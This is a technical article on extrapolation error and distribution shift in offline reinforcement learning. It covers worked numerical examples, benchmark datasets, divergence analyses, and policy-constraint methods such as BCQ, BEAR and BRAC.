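# Extrapolation error and distribution shift in offline reinforcement learning

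## Learning a policy from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns to make a series of decisions from a fixed record of past decisions, such as a hospital's treatment notes or the logs of a robot arm. The program works out a rule for acting from this record and cannot try any actions during training. Older papers call the field batch reinforcement learning. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) prefers "offline" because "batch" also means the small sample of data that a network processes in one training step.

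Ordinary reinforcement learning is a process of trial and error in which the program acts, observes the result and adjusts, often over millions of attempts. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends the offline approach where such exploration is expensive, dangerous, slow or ethically impossible. Several of these usually apply in medicine. A program that learned insulin dosing by experiment would have to give bad doses to real patients, and Levine and colleagues consider it out of the question to deploy a partially trained program on them. Hospitals do have records of patients their physicians have already treated. Researchers have used such records to study insulin management in intensive care, in *Insulin4RL* (2026), and the treatment of children on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs, in *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric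 ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (2026). Interaction with particle accelerators is also expensive, and *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) names their archived operating logs as a natural dataset.

Algorithms that learn a policy from a fixed dataset tend to overestimate the value of actions that never appear in it, and the resulting policy then performs poorly when deployed.

### States, actions and values

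The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent (the program that makes the decisions) is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a numerical reward r, and arrives in a next state s′. For insulin, the state might hold a patient's recent glucose readings, the action would be a dose, and the reward might be high while glucose stays in a safe range. Together, (s, a, r, s′) form a transition. A trajectory is a chain of transitions, such as one patient's stay from admission to discharge. The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action. This is doubtful for a patient, whose record shows only symptoms and test results, and Levine and colleagues think a partially observed version of the process may suit medicine better.

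A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. A reward a hundred steps away has about 0.37 times the weight of an immediate reward when γ = 0.99, and almost no weight when γ = 0.9.

The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy after that, so V(s) is the average of the Q-values over the actions the policy would choose. An agent with accurate Q-values for the best policy can act optimally using only these values, by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

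Q-values at neighbouring steps have to agree with one another. For the best policy the condition, a form of the Bellman equation, is:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

where the maximum runs over all the actions a′ available in s′. Q-learning turns the equation into a training rule. For each transition in the data it computes the Bellman target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), and moves the current estimate of Q(s, a) towards it.

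Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works through an example with three states in a row. Only the step out of the last state gives a reward, which is 1, and γ is 0.9. Q-values start at 0. In the first episode the agent takes that step, and the step's Q-value becomes 1. In the second episode the agent moves from the middle state to the last one. This move gives no reward, but its target is 0 + 0.9 × 1, so its Q-value becomes 0.9. In the third episode the Q-value of the move from the first state to the middle one becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Information about the reward has moved back along the row one state at a time.

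Bootstrapping means training an estimate towards a target that contains another estimate, so any error in Q(s′, a′) passes into Q(s, a). The alternative is to wait until the trajectory ends and use the rewards actually received. According to Murphy, this avoids the instability that bootstrapping can cause but is often much less efficient.

A table can hold values for three states but not for every possible camera image or patient record, so a neural network replaces it, and then every update to the network also moves its targets. Murphy compares this to a network "chasing its own tail". The usual remedy is a target network, an older copy that supplies the targets and is updated only occasionally, perhaps once every thousand iterations. Some instability can remain. Researchers call the combination of function approximation (such as a neural network), bootstrapping, and data from a different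 policy the "deadly triad". In a classic example that Leemon Baird published in 1995, every reward and every correct value is 0, and the data contains both available actions in every state, yet the parameters of the estimate grow without limit. Bootstrapped training can therefore go wrong even when no action is missing from the data, and missing actions add a further difficulty.

Finding the action with the highest Q-value is hard when actions are continuous, such as motor torques, rather than a few discrete choices. Actor-critic methods handle this with two networks: a critic that estimates Q-values, and an actor, which is the policy and is trained to choose actions with high estimated Q-values. The critic's target becomes r + γ Q(s′, a′), where the actor supplies a′. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a widely used example.

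### Off-policy learning is not yet offline learning

An on-policy method learns about the policy that is currently acting. Murphy's example is SARSA, named for the items it uses (s, a, r, s′, a′). The a′ in its target is the action that the current policy takes next. An off-policy method can learn about one policy from data that another produced. Q-learning is off-policy because the maximum in its target does not depend on what the data-collecting policy did next. Off-policy agents usually keep past transitions in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it.

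Although off-policy methods are meant to learn from any data, they lose a source of correction when the dataset is fixed. The code change is trivial, since it only requires filling the buffer in advance and setting the number of new steps to zero. In ordinary off-policy training, however, the policy being trained keeps adding transitions to the buffer. If the critic overestimates an action's value, the actor begins to choose that action, the agent tries it in the environment, and the lower-than-expected reward pulls the estimate down. An offline agent never takes the action during training, so no new transition corrects the estimate. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) adds that fresh experience also limits how far the data can drift from the policy in training.

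Off-policy methods can fail when they train on a fixed dataset. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, noted that the best off-policy algorithms of the time could produce diverging Q-values when trained on an expert's trajectories, and *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that standard agents such as SAC can still fail catastrophically on fixed data. Other attempts have succeeded. Levine and colleagues cite QT-Opt, a 2018 Q-learning system that learned to grasp objects from camera images using about 500,000 logged attempts, although further practice on the robot improved it considerably. They also observe that unconstrained actor-critic methods can do very well on data from a uniformly random policy, where no action is out of distribution, so the composition of the dataset matters as much as the fact that it is fixed.

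In classical offline reinforcement learning, the learned policy is deployed without further training. In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that this setting is too narrow now that language models and robots routinely keep learning after the offline stage. If offline training leaves almost no probability on unfamiliar actions, the good ones may be hard to recover later. Their proposal changes the goal of offline training, but the learner still cannot check its estimates during that training.

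### Copying the data

The simplest way to learn a policy from a fixed dataset is behavioural cloning, which ignores the rewards and trains the policy by supervised learning to predict the recorded action from the recorded state. It uses no critic and no bootstrapping, so it cannot overestimate the value of an action.

A clone usually performs only about as well as the behaviour policy, the policy or mixture of policies that produced the data. That may be enough if the operators were skilled, but *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* points out that imitation often cannot surpass mediocre ones. Doing better requires different choices in at least some states, which Levine and colleagues describe as answering counterfactual questions about what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise. Supervised learning normally assumes that a model will see the same kind of data in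 use as in training, and an offline learner has to deliberately break that assumption to improve on its data.

### Unfamiliar actions and unfamiliar states

The result is distribution shift, a difference between the states and actions in the dataset and those the learned policy produces. Shifts in actions and states cause errors at different times.

Unfamiliar actions corrupt value estimates during training. In the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the state s′ comes from the dataset, but a′ is the action with the highest estimated value or the one the actor proposes. If the behaviour policy never took that action in s′, the dataset has no outcome from which to learn its value directly, and any error in the network's estimate, called extrapolation error, enters the target. Taking the maximum makes the problem worse because it favours actions whose values are overestimated.

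The support of the data in a state is the set of actions to which the behaviour policy gives non-zero probability. A finite dataset gives only a rough estimate of the support, so Ni and colleagues use the set of actions whose frequency in the recorded data for that state exceeds a small threshold. This set is empty for states that are not in the dataset.

Levine and colleagues point out that standard Q-learning and actor-critic methods evaluate only states from the dataset during training, so a shift in states does not affect training. The shift matters after deployment, when the policy makes different choices from those in the dataset and reaches states it was not trained on.

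A 2011 theorem by Stéphane Ross and colleagues, which the tutorial reproduces, shows how much this can harm even a simple clone. Suppose the dataset gives the optimal action for every recorded state, and the clone errs with probability ε on states like those. Over H decisions, the best available bound on its expected number of mistakes grows with H²ε, because a mistake at any of the H steps can take the agent to a state where the error rate ε no longer applies, and it may then keep making mistakes for the rest of the trajectory. If the learner can instead run its own policy, collect the states it reaches and obtain the optimal actions for them, the bound grows only with Hε. With 100 decisions and an error rate of one in a thousand, the two bounds are 10 mistakes and 0.1, leaving aside a constant. These are worst-case figures, and in some environments the agent may recover from its mistakes.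 Still, the theorem assumes perfect labels, which real datasets seldom provide.

Training and deployment are less clearly separated for methods that learn a model of the environment and train the policy inside it. The policy can reach imagined states outside the dataset during training, and *RENEW* (2026) describes how the policy will find and exploit the transitions that the model gets wrong.

### The usual datasets and the normalised score

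Most published experiments use simulators, where researchers control what produced the data and can test the finished policy by running it. The most common tasks involve three simulated walking or running robots called Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. D4RL, a widely used benchmark collection, supplied several datasets for each, and its labels for them are now in common use. The table follows the descriptions in Fu and colleagues and in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026), and the sizes come from the original D4RL release.

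| Dataset | Source of the data |
|---|---|
| Random | A policy with random initial weights and no training; 1 million steps |
| Medium | One SAC policy whose training stopped early, at roughly a third of expert performance; 1 million steps |
| Medium-replay | The whole replay buffer from training up to the medium level; about 100,000 to 200,000 steps |
| Medium-expert | Medium and expert data in equal parts; 2 million steps |
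| Expert | A fully trained SAC policy |
| Full-replay | The whole replay buffer from the first random steps to the end of training |

Expert data contains little besides good behaviour, so almost any departure from it leads to unfamiliar actions. Replay data covers far more of what the robot might do, but its quality is very uneven. The mixed datasets combine good and mediocre trajectories, and plain behaviour cloning learns from both. Other tasks in the collection use data from hand-written controllers or people. For a simulated robot hand that has to hammer a nail or open a door, the human dataset has only 25 trajectories per task.

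Raw returns differ widely between tasks, so Fu and colleagues put them on a common scale:

normalised score = 100 × (policy's return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

A score of 0 matches the average return of an agent choosing actions uniformly at random, and 100 matches an expert. If the random agent averages 200 and the expert averages 10,200, a policy that averages 5,200 scores 50. A policy can also score below 0 or above 100, because the random and expert returns are only reference points. The expert is a trained SAC agent for the three running robots and the hand-designed controller that collected the data for the simpler mazes. For some harder tasks, Fu and colleagues instead used an estimate of the highest possible score. Two policies that score 80 on different tasks may therefore be at different distances from the best achievable behaviour. Calculating a score also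 requires running the policy in the simulator, which a hospital with only its patient records cannot do.

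## How errors on unseen actions arise and spread

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, introduced the term extrapolation error for errors in the estimated values of unseen actions. A single wrong estimate would do limited harm, but Q-learning selects the estimates that are too high and uses them to update other values.

Suppose three actions are possible in state s′, each worth 10, but the behaviour policy only ever took one of them, so the dataset has no outcomes for the other two. The network's estimates for those two depend on its architecture, its initial weights and what it has learned from similar inputs. Say they are 7 and 13. The two errors cancel on average, but the Bellman target uses the maximum, 13, so the target for the action that led to s′ is 3γ too high. Extrapolation error need not be positive, as Fujimoto and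 colleagues point out, but maximisation turns it into persistent overestimation. In an actor-critic method, the actor has the same effect.

Bootstrapping then carries the error to earlier states. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, wrote this as a bound. Let ζₖ(s, a) be the distance between the estimate and the optimal value after k rounds of Q-learning, and let δₖ(s, a) be the error newly made in round k when the network fits its targets. Then:

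ζₖ(s, a) ≤ δₖ(s, a) + γ max E[ζₖ₋₁(s′, a′)]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ and the expectation over the next state s′. Training reduces δ on the pairs in the dataset, but nothing directly reduces it on the missing ones, and the maximum lets the worst of them through. Kumar and colleagues illustrated the result in a small grid world. The goal was in the bottom-left corner, but the data came from a policy that nearly always walked to the bottom right. Ordinary Q-learning spread large errors from the rarely visited parts of the grid into the well-recorded parts. A value can therefore be badly wrong even for an action with plenty of data, because of a poorly recorded action several steps later.

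An overestimate can be useful in online learning because it leads the agent to explore where it knows little. Offline, no new data corrects the overestimate, and it can also compound. Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021) observe in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* that neural networks are smooth, so raising the value of a recorded action tends to raise the values of similar actions. If the inflated target came from one of those similar actions, the target rises too.

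### A state that loops to itself

This feedback can occur with a single state. Suppose every action leads back to that state, and the dataset holds only action 1, with reward 1. With γ = 0.99, repeating that action forever has a true value of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. The critic is linear, Q(a) = w·a, and the policy may choose any action up to 1.05. Q increases with a whenever w is positive, so the policy picks 1.05.

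Each update fits the line exactly to the one recorded action. Since Q(1) = w, the new w is simply the target:

w ← 1 + 0.99 × 1.05 × w = 1 + 1.0395 w

Each round multiplies the old estimate by more than 1, so w grows without limit. If the target uses the recorded action instead, the update is w ← 1 + 0.99 w, and w climbs slowly to the correct value.

| Updates from w = 0 | Target uses action 1.05 | Target uses action 1 |
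|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 9.6 |
| 50 | 150 | 39.5 |
| 100 | about 1,190 | 63 |
| 200 | about 58,600 | 87 |

The estimate w grows without limit even though the reward is correct, the fit to the data is perfect at every step, and the chosen action is only 5% beyond the recorded one. This happens whenever γ times the chosen action exceeds 1, which here means any action above about 1.0101. Below that threshold w converges, but not necessarily to the correct value. If the policy could choose actions only up to 1.005, w would converge to about 198, nearly twice the correct value, and the training curve would look normal.

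Gulcehre and colleagues proved a similar result for a small neural network. Their dataset contains the whole optimal path, which is a single rewarded step, and two unrewarded transitions, the second of which ends in a state with no recorded actions. The network's estimate for that state is β times its estimate w for the state before it, and if γβ > 1, gradient descent drives w to infinity. The inflated value then spreads to the starting state, where the agent comes to prefer an unrewarded action to the only rewarded one, even though the data contain all the optimal behaviour.

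### Three causes and a recursion

Fujimoto and colleagues attribute extrapolation error to three related causes. The first is absent data. If the dataset contains nothing similar to (s′, a′), the estimated value of that pair can be arbitrarily bad. The second is model bias, which arises when the same action can have several outcomes. A finite dataset records these outcomes in the wrong proportions, so the critic learns the values of a slightly different environment. The third is training mismatch. The loss weights each pair by how often it occurs in the dataset, so the network may fit poorly the pairs that the learned policy will visit, even if they are all present.

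For a table of values, where no generalisation takes place, the error has an exact form. Let ε(s, a) be the true value of a policy π minus the value learned from the data, so that a negative ε is an overestimate. Let p be the true transition probabilities, p_B the frequencies in the dataset, and Q_B the learned values. Then:

ε(s, a) = Σ [p(s′|s, a) − p_B(s′|s, a)] × [r + γ Σ π(a′|s′) Q_B(s′, a′)] + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) Σ π(a′|s′) ε(s′, a′)

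where the outer sums run over next states s′ and the inner ones over next actions a′. The first part is the error made at this step, which is the mismatch in transition probabilities weighted by value. The rest is the discounted error inherited from later steps.

For example, suppose an action gives no immediate reward and leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or to one worth 0. The dataset contains four attempts, three of which reached the state worth 10. With γ = 0.9, the learned value is 0.75 × 0.9 × 10 = 6.75, while the true value is 4.5, so ε = −2.25. An action that always leads to this one then has an error of 0.9 × −2.25, or about −2.0, even if the data on its own reward and transitions are accurate.

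If a state-action pair never occurs in the dataset, its entry in the table keeps its initial value, and the policy's estimated value depends on that arbitrary number. In a deterministic environment, one record of a pair gives its transition exactly. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that in this case a policy's value is free of extrapolation error for every possible reward function if and only if the policy visits only recorded pairs. Their algorithm BCQ applies this idea by restricting the policy to actions similar to those in the data.

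### Three experiments on Hopper

The same researchers tested how much this matters for neural networks. They trained DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an actor-critic method whose actor outputs a single action for each state, on three datasets from the one-legged robot Hopper. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

For the *final buffer* dataset, a DDPG agent trained online for a million steps, with large random noise added to its actions so that the data would cover many states and actions. A new, randomly initialized agent then trained on the million stored transitions. In the *concurrent* experiment, two agents trained at the same time for a million steps. One controlled the robot, with a small amount of noise added to its actions, and both learned from its replay buffer as it filled. For *imitation*, a trained expert collected a million transitions and a new agent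 learned from them.

The offline agent did much worse than the agent that supplied its data in all three experiments, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The final buffer was meant to be the favourable case, but its diversity was not enough to prevent these failures.

The concurrent result is the most surprising because the two agents used the same algorithm and trained on the same data. They differed in their initial weights and in which one controlled the robot, yet there was a large gap between them in every trial. When the controlling agent overrates an action, the robot tries it and the buffer records the outcome, which corrects the error. The other agent overrates different actions, and the buffer contains their outcomes only by chance, so its errors persist. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that the difference between two initial policies is enough to cause the failure.

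Training on expert data made the critic's value estimates diverge rapidly. The critic learns high values for the expert's narrow band of actions and has no examples of worse ones. If its estimates happen to rise in some direction away from that band, the actor shifts toward those actions. Behavioural cloning performed best on this dataset.

Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained SAC on expert data from HalfCheetah. The returns were negative while the Q-values were very large and positive, and a larger dataset did not fix the problem. More data usually reduces ordinary overfitting, but it did not reduce extrapolation error here because additional expert trajectories contain no information about non-expert actions. By contrast, Fujimoto and colleagues found that DDPG learned successfully from only 5,000 random steps in two toy problems, swinging up a pendulum and reaching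 with a two-joint arm.

Moderate errors are harder to spot than values in the billions. *Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching for Distributional Critics* (2026) measures such errors directly on a simulated puzzle task. The researchers took 128 held-out state-action pairs and moved each action in steps from the recorded one towards a random one. They then compared the critic's prediction with the average return of 64 simulated runs that began with the altered action. Across six distances, the disagreement between two separately trained critics had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the size of the error. This is encouraging because disagreement can be computed without a simulator, but six points from one task are thin evidence.

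### Tandem experiments

The concurrent experiment does not show whether bootstrapping, the data or the network is responsible. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a method for separating their effects. They took inspiration from a 1963 psychology experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, in which two young animals received the same visual input but only the one that controlled the movement developed adequate vision.

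In the reinforcement learning version, an active agent plays an Atari game and a passive agent trains on the same batches in the same order. Both use Double-DQN, a variant of Q-learning with neural networks, but start from different random weights. Across 57 games, the passive agents generally failed to learn adequately from data that was sufficient for the active agents. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. The passive network strongly and increasingly overestimated some values in only about 12 games, so growing overestimation cannot explain the whole failure.

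To test whether bootstrapping caused the passive agent's failure, Ostrovski and colleagues trained it with the active agent's targets. Its overestimation disappeared, but its performance improved only slightly, and it still failed in all but the easiest games. They conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the problem but does not cause it.

In a harder test, the researchers trained an agent, froze its policy and let it keep generating data, while a copy with identical weights continued training on that data. The copy needed to do little more than stay as good as it was, but its performance collapsed quickly in all but the easiest games. It also collapsed when the copy learned by plain regression on the returns the frozen policy actually obtained, which involves neither bootstrapping nor a maximum. The regression error became small on the recorded actions, but the value estimates were wrong for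 actions the frozen policy rarely took. Some of these estimates were too high, so the agent picked bad actions when it chose the highest-valued one.

Fujimoto and colleagues give a two-state example in which a learner values the recorded actions correctly but still chooses a bad policy. The optimal policy alternates between action A in the first state, which gives a reward of 1, and action B in the second, which gives no reward and leads back to the first. The dataset contains only these two transitions. A learner that values each action by its nearest recorded example gets both recorded values exactly right, about 5.3 for A and 4.7 for B when γ = 0.9. But it has seen A only in the first state, so it also assigns 5.3 to A in the second state and chooses A everywhere.

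Data quality strongly affected the results of the tandem experiments. The active agent normally takes a random action with a small probability. When Ostrovski and colleagues raised that probability, the passive agent did better relative to the active one, because the data contained more actions to which the active agent assigned lower values. The game's own randomness, which occasionally repeats the previous action, did not help because it adds no new actions to the data. A larger replay buffer mostly delayed the failure. Replacing 10% to 20% of each batch with the passive agent's own experience substantially reduced the performance gap between the two agents, and replacing half closed it.

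Extra training on the same data made the passive agent worse, so insufficient training does not explain the gap between the two agents. In small control tasks, the gap tended to shrink with wider networks and grow with deeper ones. When the passive agent used all but the last layer of the active agent's network and trained only its own last layer, it performed as well as the active agent. The researchers interpreted this as evidence that a flexible network trained on narrow data generalises wrongly to rare actions, but the shared layers also gave the passive agent features learned through interaction.

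Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture more broadly that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed data distribution unless something regularises it. Their experiments support this for buffers of around a million transitions. Others had reported strong results using the full 200 million transitions of an Atari agent's training, and Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of data.

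If the damage comes from choosing unfamiliar actions with unreliable value estimates, an ordinary critic should be adequate when it only has to compare familiar actions. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives some support for this. Even a plain Q-learning critic performed strongly when it only ranked candidate actions proposed by a behaviour-cloned actor.

### How the network extrapolates

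Critics used in practice often extrapolate in a nearly straight line, as in the self-loop example. Most are built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Xu and colleagues showed in 2021 that such networks quickly become linear as inputs move away from the training data. A value that is rising at the edge of the data therefore tends to keep rising beyond it.

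*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) divides unseen actions into those inside and those outside the convex hull of the recorded actions in a state, which is the smallest convex region that contains them all. If the recorded actions are −0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, the hull is the interval from −0.2 to 0.5. An unseen action inside it, such as 0.3, has data on both sides, which limits how far off its estimate can be. An action outside it, such as 0.9, has data on only one side, and nothing keeps its estimate from being too high. With more action dimensions, there are more directions in which to leave the hull, and estimates that rise in just one of them can be enough to lead the policy outside the hull.

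The researchers trained critics on D4RL datasets using only recorded actions in the targets, then found the action each critic rated highest. They measured the size of each action as a fraction of the largest possible size. On the medium Hopper data, recorded actions averaged 0.62 and the highest-rated actions 0.95. On three other datasets, from a robot hand and two mazes, recorded actions averaged 0.81 to 0.84 and the highest-rated ones 0.98 or 0.99. The critics thus rated extreme actions highest even though no unseen action had entered their training targets.

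When unseen actions do enter the targets, Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, can say when the values will run away. Their analysis uses the neural tangent kernel, G(x, x′), which measures how much a training update at input x changes the network's output at x′. It is the inner product of the gradients of the two outputs with respect to the weights. Let x be a recorded state-action pair and x* the next state paired with the policy's chosen action. An update that raises Q(x) in proportion to G(x, x) also raises Q(x*) in proportion to G(x*, x), and hence the target by γ times as much. If

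γ G(x*, x) > G(x, x)

the target moves away faster than the estimate approaches it. Yue and colleagues call this self-excitation. In the self-loop example, G(x, x) = 1 × 1 and G(x*, x) = 1.05 × 1, so the condition reads 1.0395 > 1.

For a whole dataset the two sides become matrices, and training diverges if the difference γG(X*, X) − G(X, X) has an eigenvalue with a positive real part. During training on D4RL tasks, the largest eigenvalue rose to large positive values as the Q-values grew rapidly. In one run with simple gradient descent, the researchers fitted their formula to steps 450 to 500 and predicted that the estimates would become infinite at step 605, which is when the network broke down. The theory assumes that the policy's chosen actions and the direction of the kernel eventually stop changing. Both happened in their experiments, but they could not explain why. The analysis also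 omits the slowly updated target networks that most practical algorithms use.

Ordinary ReLU networks are prone to self-excitation because their kernel can be larger at distant points than nearby. In a two-dimensional example, an update that changed the output at (0.1, 0.2) changed the output at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much. With layer normalisation, which rescales the signals within each hidden layer to a standard mean and spread, the influence of an update instead decreased with distance.

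Layer normalisation can greatly improve performance. Yue and colleagues added it to the critic of Diffusion-QL, a method that combines Q-learning with a penalty for leaving the data, and tested it on AntMaze, a set of tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot must find its way through a maze. The average score over six mazes, measured across the last ten checkpoints, rose from 29.6 to 80.8. The best checkpoints scored 75.4 without layer normalisation and 87.4 with it, so much of the gain came from preventing a good policy from collapsing later in training.

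The benefit of layer normalisation also depended on the amount of data. The researchers kept a random 1% of the transitions in nine locomotion datasets, which left many transitions ending in states with no recorded action. Every algorithm they tried diverged on this reduced data, including those designed to prevent divergence. Adding layer normalisation raised the combined score of CQL, which pushes down the values of unseen actions, from 50 to 300, but it changed little on the complete datasets.

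Layer normalisation limits how high value estimates can go, but it does not make them decrease as actions move away from the data. In the experiment on which actions critics rate highest, adding it barely moved those actions, from 0.95 to 0.94 on Hopper and not at all on the other three datasets. Controlling the values also does not guarantee a good policy. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026) compares online SAC agents trained on Walker2d with and without layer normalisation. A warning system for diverging values flagged 17 of the 32 ordinary runs and none of the normalised ones. But among the pairs in which neither run triggered a warning, the normalised agents ended with about a third of the ordinary agents' return. These agents could collect new data, so the result does not transfer directly to the offline setting, but it shows that stabilising the values can reduce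 return.

A network cannot learn the true values of actions beyond its data, so *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* aims only to keep estimates outside the convex hull of the data below the best value inside it. It uses two measures. The first multiplies all rewards by a large constant and applies layer normalisation. Larger targets force the network to distinguish more finely between inputs, so raising the value of a recorded action has less effect on distant ones. The second trains the critic to give the lowest possible value to actions the robot could never perform, typically 100 to 1,000 times beyond the permitted range. This lowers the value function at the edges and leaves the values of possible actions mostly unchanged. Performance fell when the penalised actions were too close to the permitted range.

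The combined method, PARS, scored 66 and 51 on the two largest AntMaze datasets, where the best of ten earlier methods reached 22 and 14. These scores cannot be credited to better extrapolation alone, because PARS also uses several critics and a penalty that keeps the actor near the data, and the researchers tuned it over about ten hyperparameter settings. In separate comparisons on the same benchmark, however, larger rewards consistently helped when the critic had layer normalisation, and penalising impossible actions helped further.

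## Keeping the policy close to the data

A policy constraint keeps the policy from acting on the critic's estimates for unfamiliar actions, but it does not correct those estimates. Because the actor's choices also enter the Bellman targets, constraining the actor reduces the number of inflated values used to train the critic. After deployment, the agent mostly takes actions whose outcomes are in the dataset. However, the policy may have to pass up better actions because they are rare in the data. Some algorithms rule out actions far from the data, while others subtract a penalty that grows with the distance.

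### Choosing among proposed actions

Fujimoto and colleagues designed BCQ (batch-constrained deep Q-learning) so that the critic only has to compare actions the data could plausibly contain. To compute a Bellman target for next state s′, it works as follows:

1. A generative model, trained on the dataset to produce actions like those recorded in a given state, proposes n candidate actions for s′.
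2. A small network shifts each candidate by at most Φ, in whatever direction raises the critic's estimate.
3. Two critics value each shifted candidate, and BCQ averages their estimates with more weight on the lower one.
4. The highest of these averages goes into the target.

The deployed agent generates and shifts candidates in the same way and takes the one the critic values most. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, it imitates the behavior in the data. As n grows and Φ approaches the full range of actions, BCQ becomes Q-learning again and suffers the same extrapolation error. The published value of Φ is 0.05, for actions that usually range from −1 to 1.

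BCQ's guarantee applies to a simpler version that stores values in a table. It requires finitely many states and actions, deterministic transitions, and a coherent dataset. A dataset is coherent if every non-terminal state reached by a recorded transition also has a recorded action, as in complete trajectories. Under these assumptions and standard conditions on sampling and the learning rate, Q-learning that maximises only over recorded actions converges to the best policy that uses only those actions. From any state in the dataset, this policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy.

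A learner constrained to recorded actions can also earn more than any recorded trajectory from the same starting state by combining parts of different trajectories, which researchers call stitching. Suppose one trajectory goes from A through B to a worthless end, and another goes from D through B to a reward of 10. The learner can go from A to B and on to the reward, although no recorded trajectory did so. The guarantee does not cover environments with random outcomes, where model bias remains. It also does not cover neural networks, where the learner is constrained to actions that are plausible according to a generative model rather than to recorded ones.

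Fujimoto and colleagues tested the neural version of BCQ on the kinds of data on which DDPG had failed. They also added a dataset of 100,000 transitions from an expert that acted randomly 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions. Using the same hyperparameters throughout, BCQ matched or beat the policy that collected the data in every test. On the noisy demonstrations it did far better than the demonstrator, while behavioral cloning and ordinary reinforcement learning both did poorly.

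### Matching frequencies or matching support

Kumar and colleagues considered BCQ too restrictive because it implicitly keeps the policy's action frequencies close to those of the behaviour policy. They argued that a policy only needs to stay within the support of the data.

Suppose that in some state the behaviour policy takes the best action, worth 10, only 5% of the time, and otherwise takes an action worth 0. A third action, also worth 0, never appears in the data, but the critic wrongly values it at 30. The algorithm measures closeness using a clone of the behaviour policy, and the clone gives this third action a probability of 0.1%.

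A distribution constraint penalises the policy for choosing actions at different frequencies from the clone. One common version maximises the expected Q-value minus c times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities are from the clone's. The resulting policy chooses each action with probability proportional to the clone's probability times exp(Q/c). A support constraint instead allows any action whose probability under the clone is above a threshold, here 1%, and lets the policy choose freely among those actions.

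| Constraint | Best action | Common action | Unrecorded action | True expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, c = 10 | 12% | 86% | 2% | 1.2 |
| KL penalty, c = 5 | 21% | 55% | 23% | 2.1 |
| KL penalty, c = 2 | 0.2% | under 0.1% | 99.7% | 0.02 |
| Support threshold of 1% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10 |

No value of c gives the best action a probability above about 22%, because a penalty weak enough to favour it also lets the policy choose the unrecorded action. The support constraint can fail too, because a dataset with 20 visits to this state contains the best action only about once, and a bad action that turned out well once by chance would look just as good.

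Kumar and colleagues derived a bound that shows the same trade-off for any set Π of allowed policies:

expected loss ≤ γ/(1 − γ)² × [ C(Π) × δ + ((1 − γ)/γ) × S(Π) ]

C(Π) measures how far the allowed policies can stray from the states in the dataset, and δ is the critic's fitting error under the worst allowed policy, averaged over the data. S(Π) is the most that one Bellman update can lose because Π excludes optimal actions. Enlarging Π lowers S but raises C. The factor in front is 9,900 when γ = 0.99, so the bound is useful for showing the direction of the trade-off but not for predicting the size of a loss.

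At each update, BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction) draws a few actions from the actor and a few from a clone of the behaviour policy, then compares them using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is small when the two samples are similar. The actor maximises the lowest estimate from several critics while keeping the average discrepancy below 0.05. A penalty weight rises when the discrepancy exceeds that limit and falls otherwise. To compute Bellman targets, BEAR samples several actions from the actor, combines the critics' estimates with a weighting like BCQ's, and uses the highest value. In simulations with few samples, MMD barely distinguished the behaviour policy's actual frequencies from a uniform distribution over the same support. This result is the only justification for treating the MMD limit as a support constraint.

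BEAR consistently outperformed BCQ on medium-quality data, a million transitions from partly trained policies, where BCQ often did no better than behavior cloning. BEAR also learned from random and expert data, while BCQ did poorly on random data. Replacing BEAR's MMD constraint with a KL penalty gave worse results on the medium-quality data.

*Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2019) put these methods into one framework, BRAC (behaviour regularised actor-critic), and its results cast doubt on the explanation based on support. BRAC subtracts a weighted divergence from the actor's objective and, optionally, from the Bellman target, to penalise departures at later steps as well. The researchers trained on five datasets for each of four simulated robots and tuned the learning rate and penalty weight separately for each variant. MMD, two forms of KL and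 the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move, performed about equally well. Measures designed to match support showed no clear benefit.

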